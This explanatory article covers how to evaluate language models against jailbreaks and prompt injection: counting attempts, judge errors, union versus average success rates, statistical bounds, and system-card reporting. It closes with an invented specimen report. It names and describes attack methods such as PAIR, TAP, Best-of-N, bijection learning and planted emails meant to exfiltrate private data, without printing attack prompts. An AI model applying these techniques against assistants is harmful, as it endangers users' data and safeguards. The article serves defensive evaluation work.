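For a language model, the threat model has to include the system prompt. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared jailbreaks against seven open models in their default state, then sent them to the same models under ordinary system prompts that gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or outgoing. For 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate, in one case from 2% to 58% on Llama 2 7B. A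 personality can also lower the success rate. Another attack, on Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 54% to 2% under one of them.

Without a jailbreak, the same harmful requests failed under every system prompt, so a test of plain requests would have missed the problem. Evaluators should therefore use the system prompt the product will have. If customers can write their own, evaluators should also test a sample of those. When Park and colleagues tried 15 role prompts like those users share, one attack's success rate ranged from 4% to 64%, compared with 14% by default.

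The threat model may also need separate limits on practice attempts and real attempts. Someone who plants an instruction in an email may get only one chance against the victim's assistant, but can first try thousands of drafts on their own account. When someone jailbreaks a chatbot directly, each practice attempt is also a real one, so one limit is enough.

### Counting attempts

If each try on an input succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

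$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. The model is equally vulnerable to each try in both cases, but the attacker has had more tries.

The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. In that comparison, Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies settings such as the randomness of the model's output, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, while GCG succeeded on 31%. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising one, and GCG had only one answer, so the two rates can't be used to tell which attack is stronger.

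Repeating a plain harmful request can succeed almost as often as using a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries, although with a different judge. A test of any attack that gets several tries should therefore include the plain request, repeated the same number of times.

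Rankings can also reverse as the number of tries grows. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 jailbreak attacks under shared limits on calls to the target model. After five calls to Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a success rate of 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a prompt. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. TAP is therefore the greater concern for a developer who limits users to a few suspicious requests, while Best-of-N is a slightly greater concern for one who can't stop repeated attempts.

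Attackers that make the same number of calls to the target can still differ in total effort. ReNeLLM needed only 3.9 calls to the target on average, the fewest of any search in the study, but it made many calls to the attacker's own model to prepare them. He and colleagues count the two kinds of calls separately because only calls to the target can trigger rate limits or get an account suspended.

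An attacker's success rate after one try isn't enough to predict the rate after several. Suppose two models each fail 20% of the time on a single try. One always fails on a fifth of the inputs and never on the rest, so its risk is still 20% after ten tries. The other has an independent 20% chance of failing on each try, whatever the input, so its risk after ten tries is 89%. Evaluators therefore have to measure the rate at each number of tries that matters, ideally as a curve from one try up to the limit.

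### Several methods for each type of attack

One attack method, or one setting of it, can miss many of the inputs that an attack could break. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran variants of two jailbreak attacks on 100 harmful requests. For PAIR, they varied the attacker's instructions and the number of rounds. For bijection learning, which teaches the model a made-up code and sends the request in it, they varied the code and the number of examples.

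| Attack | Model | Variants | Mean of variants | Best variant | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral 7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

A developer who tested only the best variant of bijection learning on Llama 3.1 8B would miss more than half of the requests on which at least one variant could succeed. The mean success rate across variants is an even worse guide, because it depends on how many ineffective variants the evaluator includes. On Mistral 7B, 15 of the 36 variants never succeeded, and leaving them out would raise the mean from 15.9% to about 27%.

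However, the union gives the attacker 36 tries at each request, one per variant, so some of the gain may come from repetition instead of variety. To separate the two, an evaluator can run the best variant 36 times on each request and compare the share of requests where at least one run succeeds with the union's success rate. For image classifiers, at least one of the attacks should work without gradients, in case the model masks them.

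Evaluators can make these comparisons later only if they have kept detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. A useful log has one line per attempt, with the input, the attacker and its settings, the attempt number, the model's full answer and the judge's verdict. A short program can then compute the union of the attackers' successes, the attack success rate at any smaller budget and the effect of changing the judge.

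### Deciding what counts as a success

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces a wrong label, but a person or program has to judge whether an attack on a language model succeeded, and the choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three models in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when they counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. When a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing, the rate fell to 2.7%, and the attack dropped from the top of the ranking to the bottom. In 31 of the 50 selected answers from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

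A judge's errors can also differ between attackers. If α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate is on average

$$t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two attackers each succeed 50% of the time. If the judge labels 76% of the first attacker's successes and 16% of its failures as successful, the measured success rate is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second attacker, the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, so its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors created the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each attacker and each model. Attacks that use strings of odd tokens need particular care because they can produce confused answers that a judge mistakes for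 harmful ones.

False successes accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers about 63% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on 50 unaltered harmful requests. With one try per request, every judge recorded zero successes. With 100 tries per request, the keyword test counted a success for every request and the language-model judge for half of them. One of the researchers, reading informally, put the figure at about 42%. Repetition therefore produced some real successes, but far fewer than the keyword test suggested.

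The requests need checking too. In a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions such as how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten prompts about political activity, only one asked for something that clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A model that answers the others hasn't failed, so counting those answers as successful attacks inflates every attacker's success rate.

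### How many trials each attacker needs

A run without a single success doesn't prove that the risk is zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the risk at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. For 300 independent trials, this means solving

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05$$

which gives a p of about 1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.

If those 300 trials were split evenly among ten attackers, the 1% bound applies only to the mixture. Each attacker had 30 trials, so the bound for any one of them is about 10%. Dividing the 1% bound by each attacker's weight of one tenth, as in the second section, gives the same figure.

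| Upper bound wanted for each attacker | Trials per attacker, with no successes | Total for ten attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 290 |
| 5% | 59 | 590 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 29,950 |

Ten separate 95% bounds may not all hold at once. To be 95% sure of all ten, an evaluator can allow each a 0.5% chance of error, which raises the bound for 30 trials from 10% to 16%. Running every attacker on the same 300 inputs is better. If none of them succeeds on any input, the union risk is below about 1% with 95% confidence, and that bound covers every attacker. This takes 3,000 runs, about as many as testing each attacker separately to the same standard.

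These calculations assume that the inputs are a random sample of those the model will receive. They also count inputs, not tries, because 300 tries on one request reveal very little about other requests. If an attacker gets 20 tries per input, those 20 tries together count as one trial.

### Filling in the cross-attack table

Each row of the table needs the same inputs, judge and budgets across its columns, or the columns won't be comparable. The table should also include the model before training, to show how much the defence has improved. If the developer has the resources, it should also include a separate model trained against each attacker alone, to show how much room for improvement is left.

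In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) built this kind of reference into their scores. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers against nine types of attack, including noise, colour shifts and warping, at 20 strengths each. For each of the 180 combinations of attack and strength, they divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy of a small network trained directly against that attack, and multiplied by 100. If a classifier has 30% accuracy and the reference network has 60%, the classifier scores 50.

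The best average score was 67.76, which the paper describes as progress, but the best worst-case score was only 3.30. Since the reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, at least one attack left even the classifier with that worst-case score at 3.3% accuracy or less, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten categories. The three classifiers with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth on average score, so a developer who chose by the average would have passed over all three.

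Changes that improved the average score often did not improve the worst-case score. In further experiments, extra training data raised the average but left the worst case about the same. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because the classifiers became more vulnerable to elastic deformation while improving against the other attacks.

None of the 16 classifiers had trained on all the attacks, and the one with the best average score had trained on fewer than 9% of the 180 combinations. The results are therefore strong evidence that protection doesn't extend to some attacks left out of training, but they don't show what training against all nine attack types would achieve. The worst-case score is also very strict, because it depends only on the worst of the 180 results.

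*Auto-ART* is more recent and tests ten public classifiers with fewer attacks. Compared with their ℓ∞ accuracy, their accuracy was 12.3 points lower on average across noise types and 23.5 points lower in the worst case. The gap between the average and the worst case is therefore 11.2 points, although the abstract gives it as 23.5. The classifiers with published profiles were weakest against ℓ1 noise.

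The worst-case figure is the lowest accuracy for any one noise type, so accuracy against the union could be lower. *Auto-ART* also used only one ℓ1 attack, and a second might have found more failures.

### Held-out and adaptive attackers

The table should have separate columns for held-out attackers, which are those not used in training. A held-out attacker is a weak test if training already covers its family, as with the token searches in *AttentionSwitch*. At least one held-out attacker should therefore work differently from the attackers used in training. Once the developer trains on a held-out attacker's successes, that attacker is no longer held out, and the next test needs a new one.

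Adaptive testing has overturned many published defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined and overturned 12, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. An adaptive attacker's result therefore deserves more weight than any result from stored prompts. The two shouldn't be averaged together, because a large set of stored prompts can outweigh the adaptive result almost completely.

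### What developers publish

AI companies now report prompt-injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks at release. The breakdown of results varies between cards. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates them by surface (the kind of software the model works in), by number of attempts and by whether extra safeguards are on. The table combines figures from that card, as VentureBeat reports them, with later figures from The Decoder and Digital Applied (2026).

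| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
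| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

At 200 attempts without safeguards, the average over the two surfaces would be about 39%. This is far too high for the coding environment and far too low for the graphical interface, so it would not help anyone deploying Opus 4.6 estimate the risk on either.

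The graphical-interface results also show why the formula for repeated attempts can't replace measurement. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 86% after ten attempts. The measured rate was only 78.6% after 200, so some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

A reader has to know whether a rate such as Fable 5's 0.41% counts attempts or scenarios. If an attacker succeeds within 200 attempts in only 0.41% of scenarios, the model is very robust. But if 0.41% of attempts succeed, independently of one another, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

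Claude Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. If those were a random sample of the scenarios the model will face, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.3%. This is a very good result, but it isn't enough on its own to call browser attacks solved.

OpenAI reports direct and indirect prompt injections separately. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* says that, according to an August 2026 update, GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, about 75 times as often. A combined figure would hide most of the remaining risk for a company whose agents read outside emails. The indirect figure is also an average over several tests. If there were five equally weighted tests, the success rate in one of them could be as high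 as 19%.

Google DeepMind reported its 2025 results for Gemini 2.5 separately for each attacker and scenario, so readers can see that TAP still worked on calendar entries. A developer could combine all these approaches by reporting every attacker's success rate on every surface, both for one attempt and for the largest realistic number of attempts.

### A specimen report

The following report is for an invented email assistant. All its figures are invented too.

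**Conditions**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Assistant version 4, with the system prompt that customers receive |
| Attacker's access | The text of incoming emails, but not the system prompt or the model's parameters |
| Attacker's goal | Make the assistant send private data to an outside address |
| Practice budget | 2,000 queries to a copy of the assistant for each search |
| Delivery budget | 20 emails per scenario |
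| Scenarios | 300, chosen at random from typical office tasks and kept out of training |
| Success | Private data appears in an outgoing message; a reviewer reads every reported success and 100 failures per attacker |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97% before training, 96% after |

**Attack success rates**

| Attacker | Role in training | Before training, 20 tries | After training, 1 try | After training, 20 tries | 95% upper bound, 20 tries |
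|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token search | Included | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Rewording search | Included | 98% | 2% | 8% | 11% |
| Human-written emails | Held out | 62% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Adaptive search | New search against each model | 99% | 5% | 19% | 23% |
| Average | – | 82.5% | 2% | 7.5% | – |
| Worst attacker | – | 99% | 5% | 19% | 23% |
| Union | – | 100% | 7% | 22% | 26% |

The union counts a scenario as broken if any of the four attackers succeeds, so it allows four tries in the one-try column and 80 in the others.

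**Findings**

Training stopped the token search, whose risk is at most about 1% after 20 tries. It greatly weakened the rewording search but did not stop it. The adaptive search still succeeded in 57 of the 300 scenarios, including 15 on the first email.

**Decision**

The assistant will ask the user to confirm any outgoing message that contains private data. This requirement will remain until the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 20 tries is below 5% for every attacker, including a new adaptive search. The human-written emails will stay out of the training set so that the next test can reuse them.
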